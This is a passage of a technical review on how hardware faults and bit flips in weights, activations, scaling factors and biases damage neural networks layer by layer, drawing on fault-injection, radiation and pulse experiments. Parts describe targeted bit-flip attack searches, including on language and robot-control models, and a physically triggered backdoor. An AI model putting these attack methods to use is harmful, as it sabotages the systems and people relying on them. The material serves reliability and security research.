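If faults occur evenly across the weight memory, about nine in ten are in the three fully connected layers. Nearly all are in the convolutional layers if they occur evenly across a memory that holds every activation. Faults in the arithmetic circuits affect each layer in proportion to its running time, which depends largely on the number of multiplications.

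Weight faults and activation faults also differ in how many values they affect. A wrong weight in VGG16's first convolution affects a whole feature map of 50,176 positions. A wrong activation in that map affects at most 576 values in the next layer, 9 positions in each of 64 maps. In the classifier, a wrong weight changes the score of one class, whereas a wrong input activation can change all 1,000 scores. Weight reuse therefore makes early weights more dangerous, but not early activations.

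The effect of a bit flip also depends on the size of the original value. Many activations are exactly zero after a ReLU, and in 32-bit floating point no single flip can turn a zero into anything above 2. An activation of 0.05, like a weight of that size, has one dangerous bit, while an activation of 40 has four exponent bits whose flips multiply it by at least 256. The largest of these increases turns 40 into about 7 × 10²⁰. A layer with large activations and few zeros is therefore more exposed to harmful flips.

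### Errors that spread and errors that change the prediction

Li and colleagues published an early and much-cited profile of how sensitive each layer is to faults in computed values. They simulated four image classifiers running on accelerators, which are chips built for neural networks. The classifiers were AlexNet; its close relative CaffeNet; NiN, which has 12 layers, none of them fully connected; and ConvNet, a five-layer classifier for CIFAR-10. They mainly injected faults into latches, small circuits that hold a number between one arithmetic step and the next.

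Li and colleagues did not have the chips' circuit designs, so they matched each line of simulator code to a hardware component and corrupted the values there. They injected 3,000 faults per latch, each a single bit flip during one run of the network. The chips read a latched value only once, so the flip enters one calculation and at first corrupts a single activation.

For AlexNet in 16-bit floating point, the activations at the end of the network were compared bit by bit with the fault-free ones. Of the errors injected at the first convolutional layer, 19.38% reached these final activations. The figures for the second to fifth layers were 6.20%, 8.28%, 6.08% and 1.63%.

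Li and colleagues attribute this decline to early errors having more opportunity to spread. That explanation seems incomplete, because an error that survives ReLU and pooling after the fifth layer goes straight into a fully connected layer, which can spread it to every output. ReLU and pooling more likely explain the fifth layer's low figure. If most of the layer's sums are negative, ReLU removes most errors immediately.

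The probability that a fault changed the prediction followed a very different pattern. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, it was very low for faults in the first two layers and highest for faults in the fully connected layers. In NiN and ConvNet, it was roughly the same across the convolutional layers, but it was higher in ConvNet's fully connected layers.

Li and colleagues explain the safe early layers by local response normalisation, which follows the first two convolutions in AlexNet and CaffeNet. In the original AlexNet design, this step replaces each value a with

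a / (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

where S is the sum of the squares of a and of the values at the same position in up to four neighbouring feature maps. A very large a increases the bottom of the fraction faster than the top, so no value can leave this step larger than about 52. In 16-bit floating point, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.05 gives about 3,277, and normalisation reduces this to about 17. The fault still does some local harm, because the step divides correct values in neighbouring maps by a similarly large number.

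Another measurement supports this explanation. After faults in the first layer, the distance between faulty and correct activations fell sharply from the first layer to the second in AlexNet and CaffeNet, but stayed roughly level through NiN and ConvNet. A level distance means a gain of about one, so NiN and ConvNet showed little of the exponential growth that the trajectory-length argument predicts. However, this test used 64-bit numbers, and a few extremely large errors would dominate the average distance.

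Normalisation may also explain why AlexNet's first layer was the most fragile in the experiments by Cheney and colleagues but among the safest here. Normalisation can shrink one enormous value, but it cannot restore the thousands of moderately wrong values that noise in the first layer's weights produces. Batch normalisation uses fixed scaling, so it does not protect against enormous values, and the safety of AlexNet's early layers is therefore weak evidence about ResNets and other networks that use batch normalisation.

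Li and colleagues give two reasons for the sensitivity of the fully connected layers. Errors there spread to all the following activations at once, and they can alter the class scores directly. The normal range of values may also contribute. AlexNet's first-layer values range from about −692 to 663, and its final scores from −5.5 to 15.8. An erroneous value of 100 is therefore within the normal range in the first layer but more than six times the highest normal score in the last. Differences in range can't be the whole explanation, because NiN's values also shrink towards the output, yet its sensitivity varies little between layers.

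### How much pooling and ReLU mask

On average, pooling or ReLU masked 84.36% of the faults before they reached the last layer. The five AlexNet figures average 8.3%, which would imply that nearly 92% were masked, so the published average may include other networks or number formats. Of the errors that reached the last layer, about 5.5% affected the final ranking of classes.

The size of the wrong values mattered more than their number. When a fault changed AlexNet's prediction, 80% of the wrong values it caused lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with only 9.67% when the fault was harmless. An early error can thus slightly alter many activations without changing the prediction, while a single large error near the output can change it.

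The number format had a larger effect than the layer. AlexNet's SDC probability was 7.19% in a 32-bit fixed-point format with 21 integer bits, and about 240 times lower in one with five integer bits.

Li and colleagues also injected faults into the buffers of a simulated accelerator called Eyeriss. With AlexNet, a flip in the buffer for filter weights changed the top prediction 3.17% of the time, compared with 0.16% for the global buffer, which holds activations between layers. This twentyfold difference fits the finding by Reagen and colleagues that activations tolerate higher error rates than weights. (Li and colleagues also convert these probabilities into failure rates for the whole chip.)

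They report that buffer faults followed similar trends to latch faults, including across layers, but do not publish the buffer results by layer. If the trends do match, then in these four networks, whether a fault hit a weight or a computed value affected the amount of harm more than the ranking of the layers by sensitivity. The experiment left out main memory, where a faulty weight can persist across many images.

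### The 2025 retrospective

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (2025), Li, Hari and colleagues summarise this work as showing that faults in later layers are more likely to cause an SDC because they are more likely to reach the output. Later layers were more likely to cause SDCs in AlexNet and CaffeNet, but NiN's profile was flat. The explanation also conflicts with their earlier measurements, in which errors from AlexNet's later convolutional layers reached the end of the network less often.

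The retrospective also collects error probabilities from later studies of more recent networks. For most of the networks it lists, between about 0.1% and 1.6% of injected faults changed the output. The figure for ResNet-50 with 8-bit integers was 0.25%. The studies used different fault models and number formats, and the retrospective gives only one figure per network and format, so it can't show whether the layer profile holds in newer designs.

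A later tool, BinFI, speeds up such measurements by using the fact that larger errors tend to do more harm. If flipping one bit of a value leaves the prediction unchanged, flipping a less significant bit probably will too. BinFI can therefore use binary search to find where the harmful bits begin, instead of testing every bit. It found 99.56% of the critical bits.

### Faults in the outputs of VGG layers

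Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020) reported a profile closer to that of the weight experiments in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*. In VGG16 and VGG19, the first layers tended to be the most critical, the first max-pooling layer was the worst, and the convolutional layers became less critical from block to block. In the group's 12-layer traffic-sign classifier, however, the last layer was the worst.

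For each prediction, the tool flipped one random bit in one random value of a layer's output, rather than in a weight. Beyer and colleagues repeated this 100 times per layer on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how many predictions still matched those of the fault-free network. A pooling layer has no weights, so its place at the top of the ranking is not evidence about corrupted parameters.

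Beyer and colleagues attribute the result for the first pooling layer to its role in extracting features. The position of the fault offers a simpler explanation. Pooling discards three of every four values, so it can mask an error in the output of the preceding convolution but not an error in the pooled output. The pooled output also has fewer zeros and larger values, so more of its bits in 32-bit floating point do serious damage when flipped.

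The same reasoning could explain why the early VGG layers were more sensitive to faults than the later ones, if the early layers' activations are larger or less often zero. Beyer and colleagues do not report the sizes of the activations, so this remains untested. This explanation would also help reconcile their results with those of Li and colleagues, whose layer profiles used 16-bit floating point. In that format, 0.05 and 40 each have only one bit whose flip multiplies them by 256 or more. VGG networks also lack the normalisation that protected AlexNet's first two layers.

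Each layer received one flip per prediction, regardless of its size. If every stored activation had the same chance of a flip, VGG16's first convolution would receive 784 times as many faults as its first fully connected layer, so the early layers would look even worse. For weights, switching from an equal number of faults per layer to an equal fault rate has the opposite effect.

Another experiment by the same group shows that the type of operation can matter as well as the layer. In a different traffic-sign classifier, faults in addition results reduced accuracy more than faults in multiplication results, although the network had fewer additions. The activation function in this network ends with an addition, so an error there goes directly into the layer's output.

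### Simulating every register

A simulator that changes one stored number can miss much of what a fault does on a chip, because the hardware often uses a number in several calculations and also stores control signals. *FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) studied this with a register-level simulation of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator. The simulation tracks the content of every flip-flop, a one-bit storage circuit, in each clock cycle.

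| Content of the flip-flop | Share of all flip-flops | Output values that a flip can corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight or input on its way to the on-chip buffer | 7.3% | All that use the number |
| Weight or input between the buffer and the end of multiplication | 37.8% | Up to 16 |
| Running sum or finished output | 37.9% | 1 |
| Local control signal | 5.7% | 1 |
| Global control signal | 11.3% | Many or all in the layer |

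He et al. simulated 60,000 bit flips, and about 17% changed the layer's output or stalled the chip. Their faster software model predicted exactly which values would be wrong, and by how much, for all 8,262 unmasked faults in weights, inputs, sums and outputs. Injecting only single flips into stored numbers underestimated the accelerator's failure rate by up to 25 times.

He et al. criticise Li et al. for using this simplified fault model and for leaving out control circuits. Only about 9.5% of the faults in global control signals were harmless, so most cause a failure whichever layer is running. How often these faults occur during a layer depends mainly on how long the layer runs, not on its position, so including them could reduce the differences in sensitivity between layers.

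The register-level results agree with two explanations for the simpler profiles, weight reuse and error size. A convolutional layer reuses each weight across a whole feature map, so a weight flipped on its way to the buffer corrupts the entire map, whereas in a fully connected layer it corrupts only one output per image. The final prediction was wrong in under 4% of cases when a fault changed one output value by 100 or less, and in over 45% when the change was larger.

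A large number of wrong values can also be decisive. When about 10% of a layer's output values were wrong, the network gave a correct result only about 15% of the time. So Li and colleagues' rule that the size of errors matters more than their number, derived from single flips in the arithmetic, doesn't extend to faults that corrupt much of a layer at once.

In these simulations, the layer containing the fault is always known. In *FIdelity*, He and colleagues calculated masking separately for each layer in 46 million software injections, covering Inception, ResNet-50, MobileNet and two other networks, but they published only totals for each network. *FIdelity* therefore corrects the fault model behind the earlier profiles but does not provide a new ranking of layers.

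Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, simulated a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours. They flipped the bit in one random flip-flop in each of 10 million runs, using random data that resembled the weights and activations of a typical network. They did not run a network, so they could not compare layers or count wrong predictions.

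They did show a kind of masking that is absent from the floating-point experiments. This accelerator multiplies 8-bit numbers, adds the products in 32-bit registers and then scales the sum back to 8 bits. If scaling drops the lowest eight bits of the sum, a flip in the lowest bit changes the result by 1/256 of a step, which rounding nearly always hides. ReLU then masks some of the remaining errors. Neither rounding nor ReLU masks flips in the final output registers.

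The 32-bit registers produced the largest errors on average, even though many of their flips disappeared. But an 8-bit output can be wrong by at most 255 steps. If each layer's step size suits its own activations, the worst possible error relative to the normal values is similar in every layer. This should reduce the differences between layers caused by enormous values, though Jonckers and colleagues did not test it.

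### What neutron beams can reveal

Researchers can choose which bits flip in a simulation, but they have less control over where faults occur when a neutron beam causes them in real hardware. In *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors*, Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues (2021) exposed a memory chip that held only the weights and biases of LeNet-5. After each completed run of 1,000 or 2,000 test images, they read the memory back and saw which addresses had changed.

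The beam caused isolated flips, stuck bits, and block errors that affected up to 2,048 addresses at once. The group suspects a brief malfunction in a circuit that serves a column of memory. Accuracy changed in ten runs, or 6.37% of the total. Six of these ran to completion, and four of the six had a block error. One block error raised accuracy from 99.3% to 99.5% by correcting two predictions.

Accuracy did not change in any run with 8-bit weights. This is consistent with the expected benefit of a limited-range format, but the 8-bit weights also took up less than a third of the memory of the 32-bit version, so the beam had fewer bits to hit.

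The addresses could in principle show which layer each fault hit, but ten affected runs are too few for a layer profile, and Matana Luza and colleagues do not publish one. They built a software emulator that reproduces the observed faults, partly so that researchers can study how those faults affect individual layers.

Block errors can also span more than one layer, which the usual practice of corrupting one layer at a time does not reproduce. In the standard LeNet-5 design, the first two layers have 150 and 2,400 weights. A block that covers 2,048 weights of 16 bits and starts in the first layer would therefore extend through most of the second.

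In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues exposed two NVIDIA graphics processors, the Tesla K40 and V100, to neutrons while the processors ran ResNet and several object detectors. The total exposure was equivalent to more than 380,000 years of natural radiation. The group could see only the final outputs, so they could not tell in which layer an error had begun.

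They also ran large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a network's calculations, to see how errors from a particle strike spread. A single particle usually corrupted more than one element of the result, sometimes part of a row or column, or a rectangular block. In their simulations of the same multiplications, flipping one bit always corrupted just one element.

They then simulated faults in the object detector YOLOv3, including group faults, which changed a result in all 32 threads of a group. A thread is one of many calculations that the processor runs in parallel. When they mixed single and group faults, the rate of errors that changed the detected objects came close to the beam result. With 32-bit numbers, the mix caused these errors at 8.66 times the rate of single flips alone.

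This is good evidence that single-flip simulations understate the danger on graphics processors. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues do not break the results down by layer, so they do not show whether the simulations also rank the layers wrongly. Group faults might well change the ranking. If 32 threads each compute one position in the same feature map, a group fault corrupts about 65% of a 7 × 7 map in the last stage of ResNet-50, but only 0.3% of a 112 × 112 map from the stem.

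### Pulses on a memory chip

Experimenters can aim electromagnetic pulses more precisely than a beam, at far lower cost. In their memory test, Breier and colleagues divided the network's weights into slices that each filled the 4 MB chip, except for a smaller last one, so they knew roughly which part of the network each pulse hit. They loaded a slice, fired one pulse, read the damaged weights back and ran the altered network on a separate graphics processor. With the probe in the best position, a pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes.

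The table shows the accuracy of the 8-bit networks after damage to a slice from the front, middle or back. The size of the last slice is calculated from the standard size of each network.

| Network | Weights in last slice | Accuracy, intact | Front damaged | Middle damaged | Back damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.3 million | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34 | 0.8 million | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
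| ResNet-50 | 0.4 million | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| VGG-11 | 2.8 million | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |

Damage to the front slice always reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. This supports the simulations in which early weights are the most fragile. But in ResNet-50 the front slice contains the stem, all 23 convolutions of the first two stages and part of the third stage, so the test can't show whether the stem is the most fragile part.

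The smaller last slices also make the later layers of the ResNets look less sensitive to damage than they are. A full slice holds about 4.2 million weights, over ten times as many as the last slice of ResNet-50. ResNet-18 has the fullest last slice of the three ResNets, and damaging that slice reduced its accuracy to 6.37%.

The front and middle slices are both full, so comparing them is fairer. Damage to the front slice was clearly worse in VGG-11 and somewhat worse in ResNet-50, but damage to either slice ruined ResNet-34. The same number of corrupted bytes can still be a different fraction of a layer's weights. VGG-11's middle slice holds only 4% of the weights in its first fully connected layer, so a pulse that corrupts 15% of the slice changes about 0.6% of the layer. The front slice, by contrast, contains the first five convolutional layers and most of the sixth.

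VGG-11's last slice lies entirely within the classifier. Damaging it reduced accuracy by 14 points, while damaging the middle slice had almost no effect. This agrees with Debnath and colleagues, who ranked VGG16's classifier high.

### Pulses on working processors

A chip that performs the calculations is harder to test, because a pulse can disturb activations and instructions as well as weights. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* describes pulses fired at a small USB accelerator. The chip ran ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11, with 256 trials for each combination of network and pulse timing.

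Some pulses had no measurable effect, and others slightly reduced accuracy or made the device hang. In 18% to 31% of trials, depending on the network and timing, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until the experimenters reloaded the model. Firing the pulse before the network started had a similar effect, so the damage did not require a calculation in progress. The pulses could have corrupted the weights, the compiled instructions or the chip's settings.

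The experiment could not identify which layer the pulse affected. Software started both the pulse and the network, and the delay between them varied by milliseconds, too much to target individual layers. There is also no published way to read the device's internal state.

The outputs only weakly indicate where the damage occurred. For 22 of the persistent failures in ResNet-50, the researchers recorded all 1,000 class scores. In 12 cases, some scores reached the limits of the number format and the network chose the same class for every image. In the other 10, the scores stayed in their normal range but the network predicted far fewer classes than usual. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* suggests that the second pattern could come from damaged classifier weights or late features, though a corrupted setting could also explain it.

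VGG-11 had many more small losses of accuracy than the ResNets, with 41 against at most seven when the pulse came during the calculation. The researchers suggest that its large fully connected layers absorb some of the damage. This would fit the memory test, where pulses to VGG-11's middle weights did not reduce its accuracy, but it remains a hypothesis.

An experimenter can hit a known layer by timing the pulse precisely. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) reports changing a single byte of a convolution's intermediate result on a microcontroller. This shows control over one chosen fault but does not compare layers. For the Intel device, the researchers plan to use a hardware trigger, which could make the timing precise enough to test one layer at a time.

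## Bit flips chosen to do the most damage

Random injection measures the average harm from a flip, so it can miss a few bits whose flips would do enormous harm. Suppose a network has 800 million weight bits, and flipping any one of 1,000 of them would ruin its accuracy. A random flip hits one of those 1,000 about once in 800,000 times, so an experiment with a few thousand injections will almost certainly miss them all, while an attacker who can choose the bit needs only one flip.

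A worst-case search looks for these bits directly. Yan, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks*, define a layer's sensitivity as the largest accuracy loss that any single flip in the layer can cause. If A₀ is the fault-free accuracy and A_b is the accuracy after flipping bit b, then

S_max(l) = the largest value of A₀ − A_b over all bits b in layer l

A security review needs the worst-case figure for a single flip because an attacker can choose the bit. The figure also matters for safety, because if a million cars each suffer one random flip a year, about one flip a year will hit a bit like those in the example and ruin that car's network. But it doesn't measure how often ordinary faults do harm, or how much harm many mild faults do together, so a review also needs the average.

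Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, tested networks with quantised weights (weights stored as short integers) against both random and chosen bit flips. They modelled low-voltage memory by giving every bit the same chance of flipping, and an attacker by searching for a limited number of harmful flips. Up to 320 chosen flips could raise a CIFAR-10 classifier's error above 90%, which is no better than guessing. Training the network to withstand such flips reduced the error to 26.22%.

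### Testing every bit

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped every bit of every parameter in eight small digit classifiers, one at a time, and ran a reduced version of the test on eleven larger networks. All 19 used 32-bit floating point. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In the networks with ReLU, between 40% and 51% of parameters were vulnerable, mostly because of the top exponent bit. They estimate that at least one random flip in 76 would do this much damage to VGG16.

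The worst case is therefore not rare in floating point, and it isn't confined to particular layers. Yan and colleagues tested the sign bit, the top exponent bit and the top fraction bit of the parameters in three networks. In every layer they list, the worst exponent flip reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

A layer's position did affect which of its weights were vulnerable. In LeNet-5, Hong and colleagues found that positive weights were more vulnerable than negative ones, except in the first and last layers, where both were vulnerable. They attribute the difference to the ReLU masking described earlier. To test this, they replaced ReLU in another digit classifier with a function that lets negative values through, and the share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50% to 99%.

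The result for the last layer may not carry over to tasks with more classes. A hugely negative classifier weight can stop the network from recognizing one class. With ten digits, that removes about 10% of the accuracy, which is right at the threshold for calling a parameter vulnerable, but with 1,000 classes it removes almost none.

Layers differ much more in their response to sign flips. The table gives the worst loss that Yan and colleagues measured from flipping the sign of a single weight.

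| Network | Weights in first layer | Weights in last layer | Worst loss, first layer | Worst loss, other listed layers | Worst loss, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, 100 classes | about 400 | 6,400 | 28.1 points | 6.4 points | 1.0 point |
| VGG16, 1,000 classes | 1,728 | 4,096,000 | 4.2 points | 0.1 points | 0.0 points |
| NIN, 10 classes | about 14,000 | about 1,900 | 1.0 point | 0.3 points | 2.4 points |

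Yan and colleagues conclude that layers farther from the output are typically more sensitive to sign flips. ResNet56 and VGG16 fit this pattern, but NIN does not, since its most damaging weight flip was in the last layer. Among weights and biases together, NIN's most damaging sign flip was in a second-layer bias and caused a 4.4-point drop.

The most damaging bit flips in ResNet56 and VGG16 were in the first layers, even though those layers have the fewest weights. A larger layer has more bits to choose from, which should make its worst flip more damaging, so individual weights in the first layers must matter much more.

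Hong and colleagues argued that sign flips cannot do severe damage because they change a typical weight by at most two. But they tested sign bits only in the digit classifiers. On the larger networks they flipped only exponent bits, so they could not have found losses like the 28 points in ResNet56.

### Ten sign flips in 48 classifiers

The most extensive evidence on sign bits comes from Galil and colleagues, who tested 48 ImageNet classifiers. They report the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. Flipping 100,000 random sign bits did little to many of the networks, but 16 lost at least half their accuracy. That many flips affects one in 256 of ResNet-50's weights, but a far larger share of a small network's.

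Ten chosen flips did far more damage, and 43 of the 48 classifiers lost over 60% of their accuracy. The simpler version of the search picks large weights in the first ten layers, in line with the second-order estimate described earlier, and takes at most one from each filter. It doesn't need any images or require running the network.

Galil and colleagues tested the role of position by restricting the search to different parts of the network. On average across the classifiers, choosing from only the first few layers, anywhere from one to ten, did more damage than choosing the largest weights in the whole network. ShuffleNetV2 gave the clearest result:

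| Layers the search could choose from | Accuracy lost, one flip | Two flips | Five flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.39% |
| First 100 | 0.19% | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| First ten | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| First two | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| First only | 59.5% | 53.7% | 88.5% |
| Last ten | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The most damaging single bit flip found in ShuffleNetV2 reduced accuracy from 69.4% to about 4%, a relative drop of 93.9%. The drop was the same whether the search could choose from the first two layers or the first ten, so it probably picked the same weight each time. That weight must be in the second layer, because a search of only the first layer, which takes the image as input, gave a different result.

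To explain why flips in early layers do so much harm, Galil and colleagues show a filter from the first layer of RegNetY-400MF, a small image classifier. The filter resembles the Sobel edge filter discussed earlier, and reversing the sign of one large weight drastically changed its response to a photograph of a Dalmatian. This illustrates how a filter can fail, but a network can survive the loss of one filter. The first flip that the search chose in this network reduced its accuracy by only 0.8%, while ten flips reduced it by 64.1%.

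A second flip in the same filter can also undo some of the damage, as the Sobel filter calculation suggested. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips reduced accuracy by 81.3%. Adding a third flip in an already damaged filter reduced the accuracy loss to 47.0%, while adding it in a different filter raised the loss to 94.0%.

These figures are lower limits on the worst case, because a search by weight size can miss more harmful bits. A refined version of the search also uses gradients from one pass with random input, and it raised the loss from one flip in ResNet-50 from 6.7% to 99.4%. But it did worse in AlexNet, causing a loss of 50.8% after ten flips, compared with 88.5% for the simpler version. The 0.01% for ShuffleNetV2's last ten layers means only that the weight chosen there was harmless, and a nearby one could still be harmful.

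Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. After ten flips chosen by the simpler search, ResNet-50 loses 51.9% of its accuracy in one table and 99.7% in another, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Object detectors and language models

Galil and colleagues also attacked networks that locate and outline objects in photographs. They flipped signs in the backbone, the convolutional part that extracts features, and left the parts that draw boxes and outlines intact. The standard score, average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when labels are correct and positions are accurate.

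One flip reduced the box score of Mask R-CNN from 0.38 to 0.01 with a ResNet-50 backbone, and from 0.40 to 0.01 with ResNet-101. YOLOv8-seg fell from 0.33 to 0.05. In one example, the damaged Mask R-CNN still outlined a dog accurately but mislabeled it, while YOLOv8-seg missed the dog and reported a bird on its tail. The results show that faults in early layers are also dangerous in other tasks. But only the backbone received flips, so the results can't show whether it is more fragile than the rest of the detector.

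Restricting the search to the first five blocks of layers made it more effective on two of three language models, Nemotron Nano 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reduced the number of flips needed to bring the score on a set of maths problems to zero from seven to two. On the third model, Qwen3-4B, 30 flips in the early blocks removed only 2.3% of the accuracy, while 14 flips chosen from all layers removed all of it. The location of the most damaging bits also varies between robot-control models. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) locates them in the first language layer of one model and near the output of another.

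### Guided searches can look in the wrong layer

Many security studies use gradients to search for the most damaging bits to flip. At each step, the search finds a promising bit in every layer, tries flipping each one, keeps the flip that raises the network's loss most, then repeats. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) ran this search on 8-bit networks in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, with five trained copies of each network and five runs per copy.

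In VGG-11, 22% of the chosen flips were in the first convolution, and they caused 51% of the accuracy loss. The fully connected layers received 13% of the flips, which caused 2% of the loss. In ResNet-20, the first convolution accounted for 24% of the loss. The six layers of the first stage together accounted for 49%, an average of about 8% per layer.

The shares of damage probably exaggerate the contrast between layers. Accuracy fell steeply during the first few flips, and most of the remaining flips lowered it by only the last few points. In one VGG-11, about 14 flips brought accuracy down to 25%, and it took another 58 to reach 11%. A layer chosen early in the search therefore receives a larger share of the damage than one chosen late, even if their bits are equally harmful.

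Fully connected networks gave a different ranking. In a four-layer digit classifier, the search put every flip in the last layer. When Hector and colleagues trained the same design with larger steps, the search put 56% of the flips in the second layer and still none in the first.

They then added a small convolutional layer at the front, with 32 filters of 3 × 3. The guided search still chose almost exclusively from the last layer, but when they restricted it to the new layer, it brought accuracy down to 20% with over 50 fewer flips. The unrestricted search had missed the weaker layer because it evaluates one flip at a time. In this network, a flip in the last layer looked best at each step, but several flips in the new layer together did more damage than a series of flips in the last.

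A guided search may not place its flips in the layers where the most harmful combination lies. Hector and colleagues recommend also running restricted searches, because an unrestricted search can make a network look more robust than it is.

### Weight size, layer size or depth?

The search used by Galil and colleagues favours large weights, and in most of their networks the largest weights are in the early layers, which also tend to be small. A successful attack on those layers therefore doesn't separate the effects of depth, weight size and layer size. Galil and colleagues do not claim to have shown that depth is the cause.

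ShuffleNetV2's largest weights are in its later layers, where flips had almost no effect, while flips in smaller weights near the input were ruinous. This helps separate the effect of a layer's position from that of weight size, but not from that of layer size, because the stem has 648 weights and the classifier has over a million.

Several results suggest that layer size matters. In all three networks tested by Yan and colleagues, the worst sign flip of a weight was in the listed layer with the fewest weights, which in NIN was the last one. The digit classifiers used by Hector and colleagues fit this pattern. Restricting the search to the fully connected first layer, which has 401,408 weights, weakened the attack, while restricting it to the convolution they put in front of that layer, which has only 288, strengthened it. Both layers came first in their networks, so being first was not enough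 to make a layer more vulnerable. But the convolution also reuses its weights across the image, so its small size may not fully explain the result.

*SANAI* describes the fragile layers in its own tests as "early or narrow", which leaves the same question open.

Yan and colleagues provide the best evidence that depth itself matters. In four ResNets with between 20 and 164 layers, they found that the worst sign flip in the first layer did more harm in the deeper networks. Amplification by later layers would produce this pattern, and the size of the first layer is unlikely to explain it because the networks had the same width. But each result depends on a single extreme weight, which could easily differ if the same network were trained again.

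The ResNets tested by Galil and colleagues do not show the same trend. Ten chosen flips reduced the accuracy of the 18-layer version by 70.6%, the 101-layer version by 72.0% and the 152-layer version by 32.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the search may have missed the worst bits in the deepest network. A fairer test of depth, which none of these studies ran, would compare layers of equal size and reverse weights that make up the same share of their filters.

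Together, the searches are good evidence that flipping bits in a few weights of small early convolutions can do extreme damage, but much weaker evidence that the damage occurs because many layers follow those weights.

### Where quantisation leaves the worst bits

Hong and colleagues found that quantisation, which removes the exponent bits, reduced the share of vulnerable parameters in a digit classifier from 50% to between 1% and 2%. The guided searches of VGG-11 and ResNet-20 showed that the most harmful weights in convolutional networks still tend to be near the input after quantisation.

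A single outlier weight can make flips in all of a layer's other weights more harmful, because the step size of an 8-bit format usually depends on the layer's largest weight. Hector and colleagues examined a published VGG-11 in which each layer had one weight of about 3 and the rest close to zero. The guided search needed only about ten flips to reduce this network's accuracy to chance, but typically needed dozens for their own copies.

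A quantised network also depends on numbers other than its weights. Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, flipped each of the roughly 47,000 bits in the file of a small digit classifier and ran each altered file on a commercial accelerator. About a fifth of the flips crashed the program, froze the device or severely reduced accuracy. Most of the harmful bits were in the program code and other parts of the file. In the region that held the weights and biases, only 0.33% of the bits were this harmful. The main exception was the output layer's biases, where one flip cut accuracy from 93% to 46%.

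Gongye and Fei traced some of the worst failures to scaling factors, the numbers that bring each layer's sums back into the 8-bit range. In one example, flipping the top bit changed a factor from 134 to 6, which pushed most of the layer's outputs to the ends of that range.

They then flipped the top bit of each layer's factor in larger networks trained on ImageNet. More than half of these flips reduced ResNet-18 to guessing, and 35% did the same to ResNet-50. In ResNet-18, flips generally did more harm nearer the input, but every second layer was less affected, which they attribute to the skip connections around it.

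This is better evidence for an effect of position than the weight searches, because one scaling factor affects a whole layer regardless of how many weights it has. The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because layers whose factors happened to be just above 128 received a much larger disturbance. Subtracting 128 from a factor of 134 leaves 4% of it, while subtracting 128 from 250 leaves about half.

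The newest results concern biases. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, point out that many systems store weights in 8 bits but biases in 32. In ResNet18, one random flip lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points in these high-precision values and zero in the 8-bit values. Across six convolutional networks, the expected squared change in the class scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical set of biases as for one in a typical set of weights.

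The difference comes from the number format. Suppose the step is 0.001 for weights and 0.02 for activations. A bias then usually has a step of 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes its product with an activation of 2 by 0.256. Flipping the top bit of a 32-bit bias changes the sum by 2³¹ × 0.00002, or about 43,000. The network then limits the result to the 8-bit range, but the error can still push an entire feature map to one end of that range. In ResNet18, a flip in a high-precision value typically changed 54% of the activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an 8-bit value.

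The small classifier that Gongye and Fei tested stored its biases in 8 bits, which probably explains why few of its bias flips were serious. In the networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, 8-bit values make up as much as 99.8% of the parameter bits. If random flips were spread evenly over such a network, only about one in 500 would hit a high-precision value, so the network's average sensitivity can look low even when most of its bias bits are dangerous.

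## Judging a network's design before safety-critical use

A layer profile gives the chance that a fault in each layer changes a prediction. To decide whether a network is fit for a car or an aircraft, an engineer has to convert that profile into failures per hour and compare the result with a limit. The conversion also requires knowing how many bits each layer keeps in memory and how often a bit flips.

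### From a profile to a failure rate

Engineers usually state such rates in FIT (failures in time). One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. For faults in stored weights,

failure rate = sum over all layers of (raw fault rate × bits stored × SDC probability)

Li and colleagues published this formula for the parts of a chip, such as its buffers. It also works for layers if every layer's weights stay in memory throughout. On a small chip that loads one layer after another, a layer's bits count only for the share of time they are in memory.

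The table applies the formula to two layers of an AlexNet with 32-bit weights. The raw rate, 20.49 FIT per megabit (million bits), comes from Li and colleagues, who extrapolated it from measurements on an older generation of chips. The SDC probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Layer | Megabits stored | Flips per billion hours | SDC probability | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 0.74 | 15 | 1% | 0.15 FIT |
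| First fully connected | 1,208 | 24,751 | 0.01% | 2.5 FIT |

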